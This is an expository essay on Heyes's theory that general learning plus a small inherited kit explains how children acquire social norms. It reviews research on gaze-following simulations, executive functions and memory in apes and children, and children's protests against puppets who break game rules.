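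According to Heyes, babies prefer human faces to those of other primates by three months, and prefer faces that look straight at them by four months. Between two and four months, they begin to shift their attention in the direction someone's eyes move. Later in the first year, they follow a person's gaze more readily if that person has just looked them in the eye, and they look back and forth between the person and the object the person is looking at. Some researchers credit these changes to new inherited abilities, including mindreading. Heyes thinks an inborn face preference and reinforcement learning are enough to explain them, because smiles and attention are more likely to come from someone who is looking at the baby, and a glance that follows eye contact is a better sign of something interesting to see.

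#### A simulated baby

Triesch, Teuscher and colleagues tested the basic idea with a computer simulation in *Gaze following* (2006). A simulated baby faces a caregiver, and there are ten other places where either of them can look. One of these places contains something interesting, such as a toy. Time passes in steps of about a quarter of a second. The toy stays where it is for at least four steps and then has an even chance of moving at each step. Whenever it moves, the caregiver looks at its new location 75 percent of the time and otherwise looks somewhere else at random.

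The baby gets a reward of 1 for looking at the toy or at the caregiver's face, and 0 for looking at an empty place. But the baby also gets bored. If R is the full reward for looking at something and h is the fraction still available when the look begins, the reward after time t is

R × h × e^(−βt),

where β is the speed at which boredom sets in. With β = 1, the reward from a fresh toy falls from 1 to 0.37 after one unit of time and to 0.14 after two. It recovers while the baby looks elsewhere. Without boredom, the baby would do best to stare at the caregiver forever.

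The baby learns when to look away and where to look next. It uses an extended version of the learning rule for the girl who stands for visitors:

V becomes V + a(r + gV′ − V).

V is now the value of the baby's current choice, and the new term, V′, is the value of the baby's next choice. The factor g, which Triesch and colleagues set at 0.8, discounts V′ because the next choice comes later. With V′ included, looking at the caregiver can become valuable partly because it leads to finding the toy.

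Following the caregiver's gaze makes the baby much more likely to find the toy. When she is looking at one of the ten places, the toy is there about three times in four, and the chance that it is in any other particular place is less than 3 percent. The baby doesn't know this at the start. It tries different places, and when it happens to look where the caregiver is looking, it usually gets a reward. Each success slightly raises the value the baby assigns to looking there when her head points that way.

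In the simulations, the baby first learned not to stare at anything for too long and to return often to the caregiver's face. Gaze-following then emerged slowly, and the average reward rose with it. The baby learned more slowly when several interesting objects were present, because it sometimes found a toy where the caregiver was not looking and formed the wrong association. In these tests, Triesch and colleagues averaged performance over 100,000 steps, or about seven hours of face-to-face contact.

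#### What the simulation takes for granted

The simulation shows that reward learning can produce gaze-following without any idea of what another person sees or thinks. However, much of what the simulated baby needs is built in before learning begins. It can tell a caregiver from a toy and can recognise the direction of the caregiver's head whenever it looks at her. Each head position also corresponds to exactly one place, whereas a real line of sight passes through many objects at different distances. *Learning gaze following in space* (Lau and Triesch, 2004) presents a separate model that handles this by using depth perception to locate the object along the line of sight.

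The model also simplifies the caregiver. She never reacts to the baby, and both stay in place. She need not intend to teach anything, but she has to look mostly at things the baby will enjoy. Triesch and colleagues argue that real caregivers do this, since they tend to look at other people and at whatever they are handling. The researchers did not base the 75 percent figure or the timing of the toy on measurements, but they report that the model works over a wide range of settings.

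The face preference has a smaller role in the simulation than in Heyes's account. The caregiver's face is no more rewarding than a toy, and the model works the same whether or not this reward value is inborn. A baby who had learned to like her father's face because he fed her would learn to follow gaze equally well. Triesch and colleagues say that other mechanisms might replace some of the ingredients. Their result therefore supports Heyes's claim that general learning can build gaze-following once a baby finds faces attractive, but it is not evidence that the attraction is inherited.

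When Triesch and colleagues changed their model's settings to imitate features of autism and of Williams syndrome, gaze-following developed late or incompletely. With Williams syndrome, the extra attraction to people may itself be the obstacle, because a baby who finds a face far more rewarding than anything else has little reason to look away from it. An engineer who wanted to build a similar learner therefore could not simply make faces as rewarding as possible.

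#### How real babies learn

Experiments with babies give the learning account some support. In 1998 Valerie Corkum and Chris Moore trained eight-month-olds to follow an adult's gaze by showing them an interesting sight whenever they did. Training babies to look in the opposite direction was harder, and Corkum and Moore concluded that simple learning was not enough to explain gaze following. Triesch and colleagues reply that a turning head draws a baby's eyes in the direction it turns, which would make it harder to train babies to look the other way, whatever the learning process. They also doubt that all the babies were unable to follow gaze beforehand.

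This pull from movement complicates Heyes's timetable. Deák argues in *When and Where Do Infants Follow Gaze?* that before six months babies respond only to sideways movement of the eyes, not to gaze as such. The early shifts of attention that Heyes places at two to four months may therefore be a simple visual reflex. Such a reflex would partly help her case, because it would often point a baby toward the right object and so make reward learning easier. But it would also be another inherited ingredient that she doesn't include in her short list.

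Other animals also follow gaze. Chimpanzees can follow it past a distracting object, and they know something about what other chimpanzees can see. Dogs follow human gaze about as well as babies of six to nine months, while wolves apparently do not. Gaze-following may be necessary for a child to learn what her grandmother disapproves of, but it is not enough, and neither is sociability like that of dogs.

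## Expanded working memory and general learning capacity

A dog can follow a person's gaze and learn to earn praise, but it acquires few of its household's norms. Heyes argues that children acquire more partly because humans inherit a greater general capacity to learn and remember. This capacity includes associative learning, through which the Victorian girl learns to stand up for visitors. It also includes the three executive functions: working memory (keeping information in mind), inhibitory control (holding back an impulse) and cognitive flexibility (switching between tasks or rules).

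On Heyes's account, associative learning is the only one of these that a child needs for every norm. The executive functions matter more as norms become harder. If the girl's brother stays in his chair and their grandmother puts down her parcels before frowning at him, the girl needs working memory to connect the frown with his failure to stand several seconds earlier. At dinner, she needs inhibitory control to leave her food alone until her grandfather starts. She needs flexibility to stand for visitors at home but stay seated when a latecomer walks past in church.

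Explicit thought about norms probably demands even more memory. To understand that her grandmother expects her to stand, the girl has to combine what her grandmother sees, what she thinks and what she will do. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, describe a study that tested whether children aged three to five understood false beliefs. Older children did better, and their ability to combine several relations explained 80 percent of the age-related variance. Children use this ability when they infer that Tom is taller than Sue because Tom is taller than Ann and Ann is taller than Sue. The finding is correlational, but it suggests that limited memory may hold back the mindreading that explicit normativity draws on.

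### Evidence for an inherited increase

The kit in Heyes's précis includes improvements to associative learning and executive functions. She sees no sign that associative learning changed in kind during human evolution, and thinks it remained equally useful for learning about people and things.

Some of her evidence that learning is general comes from other animals. Species and individuals that learn well from others also tend to learn well alone, among both birds and primates. Red-footed tortoises live alone in the wild, yet they can learn from one another in a laboratory. If the same process handles both kinds of learning, a child with better general learning ability would also learn more from other people. These comparisons support the claim that learning is general, but they do not show that humans inherited a greater capacity for it.

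For executive functions, Heyes relies on evidence about the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that is most involved in them. It is disproportionately larger in humans than in chimpanzees and has more extensive connections with evolutionarily older parts of the brain. Cantlon and Piantadosi think its size instead continues a trend in how parts of the brain grow in relation to one another, which began in an ancestor that humans share with other apes. The region may have grown because selection favoured more nerve cells in general rather than better self-control.

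A larger prefrontal cortex does not show that people inherit better executive functions, because it could either contain more inherited mechanisms for controlling behaviour or give people more capacity to learn such control.

### Whether people learn executive functions

In *Executive functions are cognitive gadgets*, a commentary on the précis, Braem and Hommel (2019) argued that Heyes had not taken her own theory far enough. They proposed that associative learning, with help from other people, also builds the executive functions. One of their reasons was that a separate mental supervisor would itself need explaining. If inhibitory control stops the girl from eating too soon, something has to determine when that control should act. Through associative learning, the sight of her grandfather's untouched plate could come to trigger restraint.

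Their main evidence is that experience easily changes executive functions, and that these changes depend closely on context. Heyes had used the same two features to argue that people learn to imitate. Adults usually prefer repeating a task to switching to another, but this preference shrinks or disappears if experimenters reward switching or make it more frequent. People who practise holding back a response to a particular stimulus are later slower to respond to it in an unrelated task. "Brain training" programmes can improve performance on the tasks people practise but rarely on others. If the girl had one general faculty of self-control, practice at the dinner table should also help her sit still in church.

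Braem and Hommel also point out that executive functions do not mature until about adolescence and that parenting affects their development. In *Rethinking individual differences, relevance, and engagement from a contextual framework*, Niebaum and Munakata likewise report that performance on laboratory tests improves dramatically across childhood. Young East Asian children often do better on such tests than Western children. In one study, conflicting responses interfered less with Calvinists' performance, and more with Catholics', than with that of matched adults.

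The training experiments are the strongest part of this case because they change people's experience directly. But they show that learning adjusts executive functions people already have, and learning could also adjust an inherited ability. Improvement during childhood may come partly from brain maturation. The comparisons between cultures and religions cannot separate the effect of upbringing from the many other differences between the groups.

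#### What heritability can show

Braem and Hommel argue that learning builds executive functions, although differences in these functions are partly heritable. They suggest that people may inherit differences in the dopamine systems that support both learning and control.

Marco Del Giudice, another commentator on the précis, gave an example that helps their case, although he was criticising Heyes. Interest in chess and aptitude for it are about 40 to 50 percent heritable, but nobody inherits knowledge of the game. Heritability measures how much genetic differences contribute to differences among people in a particular population. The start-up kit concerns differences between humans and other apes, and all humans may share the genes responsible. Twin studies therefore cannot settle whether executive functions belong in the kit.

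#### An inherited framework for control

Carruthers argues in *Innateness in Mind* that executive functions have a larger inherited basis. In his view, humans share with other animals an unlearned mental architecture, including networks for making decisions and directing attention and action. This is compatible with much of Braem and Hommel's evidence, because genes could lay out these networks and a child could still learn from her family when to use them.

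Carruthers also doubts that strengthening associations can explain even simple conditioning. If experimenters double both the delay between a signal and a reward and the gaps between trials, animals need no more rewards to learn the connection. For example, a 20-second delay with 200-second gaps is no harder than a 10-second delay with 100-second gaps. If learning merely strengthened links between events close together in time, the longer delay should make it harder. Carruthers thinks the animals' learning depends on representing and computing with information.

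The proposal that associative learning builds executive functions is less simple than it sounds. If associative learning already includes ways of representing time and comparing intervals, a start-up kit with only that one general ability could still contain a lot of inherited structure. This does not refute Heyes, who is not committed to any one mathematical model of learning.

### What Heyes conceded

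In her reply, Heyes accepted that Braem and Hommel's proposal was plausible. Under this proposal, humans might have better executive functions because genes improved associative learning and because children receive the right social input, without any separate genetic improvement in executive functions. She did not say the evidence had established this, and she encouraged more research.

This version removes one item from the start-up kit, so associative learning has to explain both how children learn that standing brings smiles and how they become able to wait, switch between rules and keep several things in mind. The concession may explain why Heyes's 2023 list omits executive control. The list still includes a greater capacity to remember, but she doesn't say whether this means working memory, long-term memory or both.

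The concession also affects the argument about tolerance. If the uncle who stays calm when a child spills soup on him is controlling his anger, and people learn such control, then some of the tolerance children depend on is a product of culture. Adults would have to acquire it before they could pass on much else. This need not be circular, since slightly calmer adults could have raised slightly calmer children over many generations, but it makes early human groups harder to explain.

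Heyes immediately questioned how wild animals could get enough of the right social interaction to develop their executive functions. Other species clearly have such functions. For instance, Bobrowicz, Johansson and Osvath (2020), in *Great apes selectively retrieve relevant memories to guide action*, gave chimpanzees and an orangutan tool-use tasks that evoked conflicting memories. The conflict affected the apes' performance, but they overcame it and acted on the more relevant memory.

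Braem and Hommel can answer part of this doubt. An animal might develop a basic form of self-control from the results of its own actions, for example by finding that fruit tastes better if it waits. Only humans' greater self-control would then require teaching and conversation. But larger-brained animals, including apes, elephants and dolphins, are better than marmosets and rats at overcoming a habitual or tempting response. Differences in social input seem unlikely to explain this whole pattern, so genes probably contribute. They might improve associative learning, as Heyes now allows, or self-control itself.

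Cantlon and Piantadosi favour an inherited advantage in control because children already do well compared with other primates at age two or three. This is weak evidence against a cultural explanation, since by then a child has spent thousands of hours with people who tell her to wait, stop and try again. A better test would compare young animals of the same species that had either plenty of social contact or little, but equal practice with objects. If both groups showed the same self-control, it would be hard to maintain that executive functions always depend on social contact.

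### What apes can hold in mind

The size of the human advantage is hard to measure because apes and children rarely take exactly the same test. Völter, Reindl and colleagues (2022), in *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees*, gave 185 children aged three to five and 55 chimpanzees three non-verbal tasks for each executive function. In one test of inhibitory control, they had to choose an opaque box containing a reward over a transparent one whose reward they could not reach. In one test of working memory, they had to remember which of four boxes contained a reward while searching a second set. The table gives the average scores on the three tasks for each function, where 1 is a perfect score.

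| | Children | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibitory control | 0.74, 0.65, 0.54 | 0.16, 0.47, 0.47 |
| Cognitive flexibility | 0.56, 0.57, 0.74 | 0.70, 0.52, 0.57 |
| Working memory | 0.51, 0.77, 0.74 | 0.37, 0.65, 0.51 |

Children scored higher than chimpanzees on eight of the nine tasks. The largest gap was in the choice between the opaque and transparent boxes, where chimpanzees scored 0.16, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the visible food kept attracting them. Chimpanzees scored higher on one test of flexibility, but they could make up to 72 choices and the children only 24. Völter and colleagues did not design the study as a direct comparison of the two species, so the gaps are only a rough guide to how the species differ.

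The study also raises a problem for any claim that genes enlarged "executive functions" as a group. Children who did well on one test of working memory did not reliably do well on the others, and the same was true of tests of the other functions. The researchers could not determine whether one, two or three underlying abilities best explained the scores. It is therefore unclear whether evolution or upbringing could improve these functions together or only separately.

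Chimpanzees' memory looks more impressive in other tasks. In *Chimpanzees flexibly update working memory contents and show susceptibility to distraction*, 13 zoo chimpanzees searched for food in a set of containers and had to avoid returning to those they had already emptied. Some remembered at least their last four choices, though performance fell when they also had to do a competing memory task. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* compares their performance with that of seven-year-old children.

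*Chimpanzees' working memory similar to ours*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, reports that humans used search strategies and chimpanzees did not. A child who opens boxes from left to right only has to remember where she stopped. Similar scores can therefore reflect different abilities, and a child might remember fewer individual choices than a chimpanzee but organise her search better. Such organisation may matter as much as raw memory for following norms.

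#### The flashed numerals

The best-known evidence that chimpanzees can match humans comes from an experiment that Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa published in 2007. Numerals appeared briefly at different places on a touchscreen, then blank squares covered them, and the participant had to touch the squares in numerical order. When five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second, a young chimpanzee named Ayumu was right about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent for university students.

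Critics objected that Ayumu had practised far more than the students. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson, among others, found that people could match his performance after practising. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe chimpanzees that practised the numeral task in 50-trial sessions four times a week for a year, or about 10,000 trials. With five numerals, the chimpanzees generally performed within the human range. With six, they got 65 percent right, compared with 80 percent for humans.

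The experiment shows that chimpanzees can quickly take in and remember the positions of several numerals, but not that their working memory is generally better than ours. The numerals also appeared all at once, whereas a child watching other people usually has to remember events that happen one after another.

### Remembering what came first

A boy who asks for a toy before taking it follows a norm, and he breaks that norm if he takes the toy first and asks afterwards. Both sequences contain the same two actions, so a child who remembers the actions but not their order cannot tell which sequence follows the norm.

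Stefano Ghirlanda, Johan Lind and Magnus Enquist proposed in 2017 that humans remember the order of events in such sequences, while in other animals each event leaves only a fading memory trace. Suppose a trace loses half its strength whenever something new happens. After "ask, take", the trace of asking has strength 0.5 and the trace of taking has strength 1. After "take, ask", the strengths are reversed, so an animal could slowly learn to respond differently to the two orders. If a third event follows, such as the toy's owner leaving the room, the strengths fall to 0.25 and 0.5, which makes the orders harder to tell apart.

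Ghirlanda and his colleagues reviewed 108 experiments on 14 species and found that humans needed far fewer trials than other animals to learn sequences. Rats took thousands of trials to do better than chance at distinguishing two sequences of three items, whereas humans were almost always right after ten. On another sequence task, humans took 30 trials to reach 90 percent accuracy and macaques took 400.

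The review left open whether apes resembled humans or other animals. Lind and colleagues tested bonobos in a 2023 study. After more than 2,000 trials, the bonobos had not learned to distinguish two coloured shapes in one order from the same shapes in the opposite order. Humans solved the task almost immediately. But a further test of whether the bonobos stored sequences as unordered traces gave no clear answer, so the experiment is stronger evidence of a large difference in performance than of this explanation for it.

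Evidence from another bonobo weakens the claim that apes cannot remember order. This bonobo grew up with spoken English and a keyboard of symbols, and it could respond correctly to both "Put some water in the coke" and "Put some coke in the water". It had more trouble with requests that named several things at once, such as giving someone both peas and sweet potatoes. One bonobo with exceptional training cannot show what apes can normally do, but its performance suggests that long experience may help an ape use order when the sequence is meaningful. Many songbirds also remember sequences very well, at least in their own songs.

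If the hypothesis is right, it challenges Heyes's description of the kit. Memory for order would be general, because it would help with language, cooking and music as well as norms. But a way of storing order that other animals lack would be a new kind of memory, and Heyes says genes mainly changed the degree of existing abilities. To keep her description, she would have to show that human memory for order is a stronger form of something apes already have.

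### Information capacity as the main difference

Cantlon and Piantadosi offer a simpler account, in which human thought became distinctive mainly because genes increased the brain's overall information capacity, meaning how much information mental systems can store and exchange in a given time. They expect other animals to have some success on tasks thought to be uniquely human, but to do worse than humans on basic tests of learning and memory. They also expect small changes in an animal's capacity to produce large changes in its abilities.

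Basic tests of learning and memory show large differences between humans and other primates. In one task, subjects had to find food under the odd one out of three objects. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90 percent accuracy and monkeys took 3,508, while children aged three to five averaged 203 and six-year-olds 96. When people and baboons had to repeat a series of positions from memory, baboons consistently did better than chance with only three or four positions, while humans managed six. In another test, monkeys' memories faded about three times as fast as humans'.

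The children's advantage partly reflects their upbringing, because even three-year-olds have played many games in which adults hide things and ask them to choose. Heyes would also predict that other animals partly succeed and that humans do better. These results therefore support an increase in general capacity, but they don't show that it explains more than the other inherited changes she proposes.

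#### Raising an ape among people

Experiments in which apes grew up with language offer a better way to separate the capacity to learn from the opportunity to learn. In one, a bonobo and a child learned from an early age to use a keyboard of symbols and to understand speech. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words), while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15.

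Cantlon and Piantadosi take such results to show that inherited social biases play a comparatively small part. In their view, these biases mainly increase how often a child encounters useful social information, and apes do not learn like children even when people give them plenty of it. The argument is strong against the idea that more exposure alone is enough, but weaker against Heyes's account of social motivation. A bonobo might also find a smile less rewarding than a child does, so an ape that hears as much speech as a child may still have less reason to learn it.

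A comparison by Esther Herrmann and colleagues fits a mixture of changes better. They tested two-and-a-half-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans on many physical and social problems. The children did better than the apes on social problems and on two tasks about causes, but about the same on most physical problems. If general capacity were the main difference at that age, the children should have had a clearer advantage in both areas. Heyes could attribute the pattern to the time the children had already spent attending to people and learning from them, while nativists could equally attribute it to inherited social abilities.

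Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that information capacity is difficult to measure directly. A task's demands may also depend on its content, and could differ between social interaction and object use. Without an independent measure, researchers can too easily attribute every human success to high capacity and every ape failure to low capacity.

### Whether more capacity is a small change

Heyes calls the inherited changes small because they adjust existing abilities. But a small increase in memory might determine whether a learner can find a pattern. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of the sequence ABAB, where a learner has to remember at least four items to recognise the repetition. Two children taking turns on a swing produce this pattern.

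Cantlon and Piantadosi compare the length of a sequence with the length of a rule that generates it. A rule helps a learner only if it is shorter than the sequence. Suppose a rule consists of the repeated part plus an instruction to repeat it, which takes as much memory as two letters. For ABAB, the rule takes 2 + 2 = 4 units, the same as memorising the sequence. For ABABAB, the rule still takes 4 units, but memorising the sequence takes 6. A learner who could remember only four letters would therefore never benefit from the rule. In Cantlon and Piantadosi's model, useful patterns likewise began to appear when a learner could remember more than four or five items.

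The swing example also shows a limit of this argument, because how much memory a child needs depends on the norm and on whether she has to grasp it at once or can learn it gradually. Over many afternoons, she could learn that Ben's turn follows Anna's and that Anna's follows Ben's. Associative learning can store each connection separately, so she never has to keep four turns in mind. But if each child gets two turns in a row, she has to remember the last two turns to know who goes next. If whoever started yesterday goes last today, she has to remember who started the day before.

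Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite mathematical results about computers. A computer whose memory grows too slowly as its input gets longer can recognise only the simplest class of patterns, while one whose memory grows fast enough can handle nested structures like those in language. But a fixed limit of seven items restricts a computer to the simplest class, as a limit of four does. So although memory can limit what a system computes, these results do not show that a few extra items took humans across a sharp boundary.

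The genetic change could still have been small. The number of nerve cells in the cortex depends on how many founding cells an embryo has and how long they keep producing nerve cells. If every founding cell divided once more before producing nerve cells, the final number of nerve cells could roughly double. So one change in the timing of growth could affect many kinds of learning without creating a specialized mechanism for norms or anything else.

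For the learner, however, the effect might be large. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an estimate that humans have about 50 times the memory capacity of baboons. Neither that figure nor Heyes's list shows how much of the human advantage is inherited, or how much memory a child needs for norms. Three-year-olds already correct puppets that break norms, although they cannot yet combine as many relations as older children. Researchers could teach young children invented norms that depend on one, two or three earlier events, and measure their working memory separately. If children with smaller memories learned the harder norms more slowly but eventually followed them equally well, extra capacity would mainly save time. If they never learned those norms however often they practised, capacity would limit which norms they could follow.

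## Whether the kit is enough

Each item in the start-up kit could help a child learn norms without the whole kit being enough. Heyes's case that it is enough has three premises:

- A child's surroundings contain enough information about norms.
- General learning, helped by the kit, can extract norms from that information.
- Natural selection added nothing specific to norms.

A child with only the kit could become a norm-follower if the surroundings are rich and general learning is powerful. Real children might still become norm-followers another way, because humans could also have inherited a norm mechanism that makes learning faster or safer. The premise about selection is meant to rule out such a mechanism. Heyes makes a similar distinction between explaining "how possibly" and "how actually", and she complains that supporters of general learning often stop at models of what could happen.

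### What a child's surroundings supply

Researchers can apply Heyes's poverty and wealth test in four ways. They can follow children to see whether an ability appears before the information needed to learn it. They can also compare individuals or groups within a society, compare societies, or compare species. An ability that varies with opportunities to learn it suggests wealth, while one that develops on the same schedule whatever a child has encountered suggests poverty, and therefore genes. Heyes thinks norm psychologists have neglected comparisons within societies and between species.

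Where there is wealth of the stimulus, the test also separates nurture from culture. The Victorian girl can learn through nurture that staying in her chair brings frowns, because she only has to notice what her grandmother does. But she has to learn through culture that the rule doesn't apply to tradesmen she has never met, because that depends on what her grandmother knows and tells her.

A comparison between China and Germany shows how the test works. Children come to prefer helping someone they have seen help another person over someone they have seen harm one, at age three in China and age five in Germany. The two-year gap is hard to explain if the ability simply matures, and Heyes counts it as a sign of cultural learning. But nativists also expect children to learn norms from their society, and an inherited mechanism might start working earlier where adults provide more relevant input.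 The gap shows that some difference between the two groups matters, but researchers would need to measure what the children heard and saw to identify it.

Children learn about sharing and helping through social play, as well as from what adults teach them or reveal in passing. In a game of shops, for instance, when a child takes the apples without paying, the child playing the shopkeeper soon objects.

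Whether the kit is enough depends on how fast a child learns. The girl who stands for visitors would need about 45 smiles to bring her expected reward to 0.9, if her learning rule used the rate of 0.05 estimated from adults' gambling choices. With two visitors a week, that would take less than six months. For a funeral norm that came up once a year, it would take about 45 years. Children who behave well at their second funeral must therefore be learning much faster or in another way, probably because somebody told them to be quiet. Rare norms thus depend heavily on instruction, and on whatever lets a child understand and remember it.

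### What would show a shortage

A shortage of information would be easiest to recognise if children's experience fitted several rules but the children all settled on the same one. Suppose adults scold a boy for knocking over cups. The scolding fits a rule against knocking cups over, but it also fits a wider rule against letting them fall. People tend to interpret rules narrowly, as being about what someone does. Some moral psychologists have used patterns like this to argue for an inherited moral faculty.

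The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues replied that general learning could produce the pattern. They used Bayesian models, in which a learner compares how probable the evidence would be under each rule. In a simple example, the narrow rule forbids ten kinds of event, and the wide rule forbids those ten and ten more. If scoldings are a random sample of forbidden events, each kind of knocking over has a 1 in 10 chance of being the next one scolded under the narrow rule, and a 1 in 20 chance under the wide rule. Each scolding for knocking something over therefore favours the narrow rule by two to one. Four of them favour it by 2⁴, or sixteen to one, so the boy can infer the narrow rule without ever hearing that letting a cup fall is allowed.

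This is good support for general learning, because the same calculation would work for word meanings or kinds of bird. But a learner who uses it must already distinguish doing something from letting it happen. Heyes acknowledges that Nichols's approach assumes rich inherited concepts, including agent, intention and cause. These are not among the human additions in her kit. Humans could share them with other apes, or children could build them early through learning, but the model does not show which.

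Carruthers uses a poverty argument to infer that humans inherit a mechanism for learning about social groups. Nine-month-olds expect speakers of the same language to be friendly with each other and are surprised when speakers of different languages are friendly. Twelve-month-olds expect a person to withhold help from an outsider who has harmed a member of that person's group. Carruthers thinks babies of this age have had little or no chance to learn that groups exist.

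The finding about language is weaker evidence than he suggests, because by nine months a baby has watched people who sound alike talk to one another thousands of times. Few babies have seen one group retaliate against another, so the finding about withheld help is more likely to involve a real shortage of relevant experience. Recordings of what infants see at home could show whether it does.

*Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* describes a similar test for norms themselves, which checks whether infants in their first year expect people to approve of those who behave like everybody else. The test requires new and arbitrary actions, because infants may already associate helpful acts with pleasant responses. Even infants who passed could have learned the general connection between conformity and approval at home, where approval and disapproval are part of daily life. A positive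 result would be much stronger evidence of poverty of the stimulus if it did not vary with how often parents reacted to what their babies did.

### Three-year-olds and the puppet

Experiments on children's protests are the main test of whether general learning can extract norms. In 2008, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello taught two- and three-year-olds simple games with new objects. When a puppet then used the objects differently, the children, especially the three-year-olds, protested and tried to teach it the game. They did not do so when the puppet did the same thing outside the game.

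The adults in that study had told the children how the game went, so the children might have been repeating what they were taught. In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) tested 64 children aged 34 to 38 months without such teaching. In one task, an adult put a block on a board and pushed it with a suction cup until it fell into a gutter. The adult never said how anyone ought to use the objects. The child then had a turn, and finally a puppet named Max lifted the board so that the block slid into the gutter.

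For half the children, the adult seemed to recognise the objects and acted as if he were doing something familiar. For the other half, he did the same action but looked puzzled and seemed to make it up on the spot. The researchers also varied whether the adult used the child's name and made eye contact, or was a stranger who worked at a separate table and ignored the child.

Children protested on an average of 2.47 of the four tasks when the adult seemed to know what he was doing, and on 1.13 when he seemed to be inventing. Whether he engaged with them made no difference. The second result counts against the theory of natural pedagogy, which holds that humans inherit a readiness to treat what they see as general knowledge when someone signals that he is teaching. Carruthers includes natural pedagogy among the inherited supports for culture, but the children in this experiment did not need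 teaching signals to start correcting Max.

Children also copied the knowing adult more faithfully, so they might have objected just because someone acted differently from how they just had. To check this, Schmidt and colleagues looked only at tasks in which the child had copied the whole action. Children still protested on 70 percent of these after seeing the knowing adult, compared with 42 percent after seeing the inventing one. More faithful copying therefore does not explain the whole difference in protest.

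The scores combine two kinds of protest. Some children used the language of norms, such as "It does not go like this!" Others gave orders, such as "Take the thing!", or handed Max the object he had ignored. An order shows that a child wants something to happen, but not that she thinks a rule requires it.

Later studies gave children even fewer cues from the adult, or tested younger children. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* reports that three-year-olds inferred and enforced norms even when the adult had given no sign of one in words or behaviour. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019), in *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others*, found the beginnings of the same behaviour in toddlers. In their first experiment, an adult showed 60 infants an action, either as a named game or as a chance discovery, and then turned away while a puppet did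 something else. Infants who had seen the action presented as a game corrected the puppet more. A second experiment had a similar result.

#### How "we" do it

These researchers explain the protests by shared intentionality, a capacity and desire to share attention, goals and intentions with other people. On their account, infants begin to share attention with others at about 9 to 12 months. In their second year they form joint goals, so a toddler and an adult playing with a board and block are doing something as "we". The toddler then expects her partner to do what "we" intended, and expects the same of a new partner. By about three, she thinks anyone should do the action that way.

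If humans inherit this capacity, as its supporters hold, Heyes's kit is too small, even if nothing in the genes is specific to norms. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023) describe children as eager to acquire norms and enforce them on others. The kit does not include this eagerness, so Heyes has to explain how it develops from more general wants.

One recent finding is awkward for the shared intentionality account. Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026) studied norms that children had made up themselves, and found that how collaboratively the children had created a norm did not seem to affect their willingness to protest when a newcomer broke it. If norms get their force from "us", more collaboration should have made the children more willing to protest. Supporters could reply that once a child treats something as a norm, how it began no longer matters to her, but that would make the theory harder to test.

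#### Familiarity and expected reward

Heyes's explanation of the protests doesn't require the child to think about what "we" do. The child has just seen the block pushed with a suction cup, so that way is familiar and Max's is an unpleasant surprise. In her experience, approval or a warm feeling usually follows when people copy adults, so she expects to miss it when Max does something else. She protests to restore the familiar action, using words that have worked on other people before.

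Familiarity alone cannot explain the 2011 result, since both groups of children saw the same action. In her reply to commentators, Heyes accepts that many of these studies control for familiarity. Her explanation therefore depends on expected reward. Copying an adult who acts without hesitation has probably brought children better results than copying a confused one, which would explain why they copied the knowing adult more.

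It is less clear why it would inspire more protest. The child has had her turn and has already copied the adult, so she loses no approval when Max makes a mistake. Heyes has to suppose that watching someone else copy an adult has also become rewarding. That is possible, but nobody has measured it. Children also did not protest less when the model was a stranger who ignored them and was unlikely to reward anyone, though another adult sitting with them might have rewarded them.

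*Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* raises a similar difficulty, because stated norms influenced children more than stated preferences did, even when the speaker was another child. A history of pleasing adults would explain this only if children had also learned that the language of norms predicts trouble no matter who uses it.

Heyes objects to the richer reading. She argues that if the children were stating norms, they had almost no evidence for them, because they had seen one person do something once. This objection applies well to the study in which the adult gave no sign of a norm, but less well to the 2011 experiment, in which he behaved as if the action were established. Three-year-olds could reasonably guess from his behavior that this was how people use the objects.

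#### An experiment to separate them

More broadly, Heyes complains that supporters of shared intentionality test their theory's predictions but rarely choose cases in which a specific rival predicts something different. She proposes two such cases. In the first, researchers could make the puppet's action as familiar as the adult's before the test. In the second, they could reward children beforehand for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If familiarity and reward cause the protests, children in the first case should protest less, and children in the second should protest when the puppet copies the adult. If the children are applying a norm, neither change should have much effect.

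In the reward experiment, if an adult praises a child for doing the opposite, she may conclude that this is the rule of the game. She would then protest when the puppet copied the adult, just as Heyes predicts, but because she had learned a new norm. It would be better for a machine to reward her by dropping a marble into a tray, because that would not convey approval. A machine could also make an action familiar. Children might watch a motor tilt the board twenty times before the adult confidently pushes the block once. If they then accepted Max's tilting, that would favour Heyes, but if they still corrected him, familiarity would look much less important.

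Both readings remain open until someone runs these experiments. Brain recordings do not show which is right. In one study, preschoolers who protested when an adult tore a page from a library book differed from other children in an early brain response to pictures of harm. Heyes thinks this difference is consistent with automatic processing, but general learning and an inherited capacity can both produce automatic responses.

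### Beliefs that change what people want

A child can learn from a single remark that an act is wrong, and may then feel bad about doing it. Neither conditioning nor a grasp of joint goals obviously explains how the remark changes her feelings. Carruthers proposes that humans inherited a much stronger version of a mechanism by which beliefs and expectations change what people value. If the Victorian girl comes to believe that staying seated is bad, staying seated begins to feel bad, even before anyone scolds her for it. Approval and disapproval then strengthen the feeling.

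Much of his evidence comes from placebos, which relieve pain because people expect relief. The expectation changes both what people report and the activity in brain networks that handle reward and punishment. In one study, patients with chronic back pain of no known bodily cause learned to think of it as a harmless false alarm from the brain. Their pain fell greatly, and much of the improvement remained a year later. Expectations also affect pleasure. People find clean air unpleasant if they expect it to smell of body odour, and enjoy a wine more if they think it is expensive.

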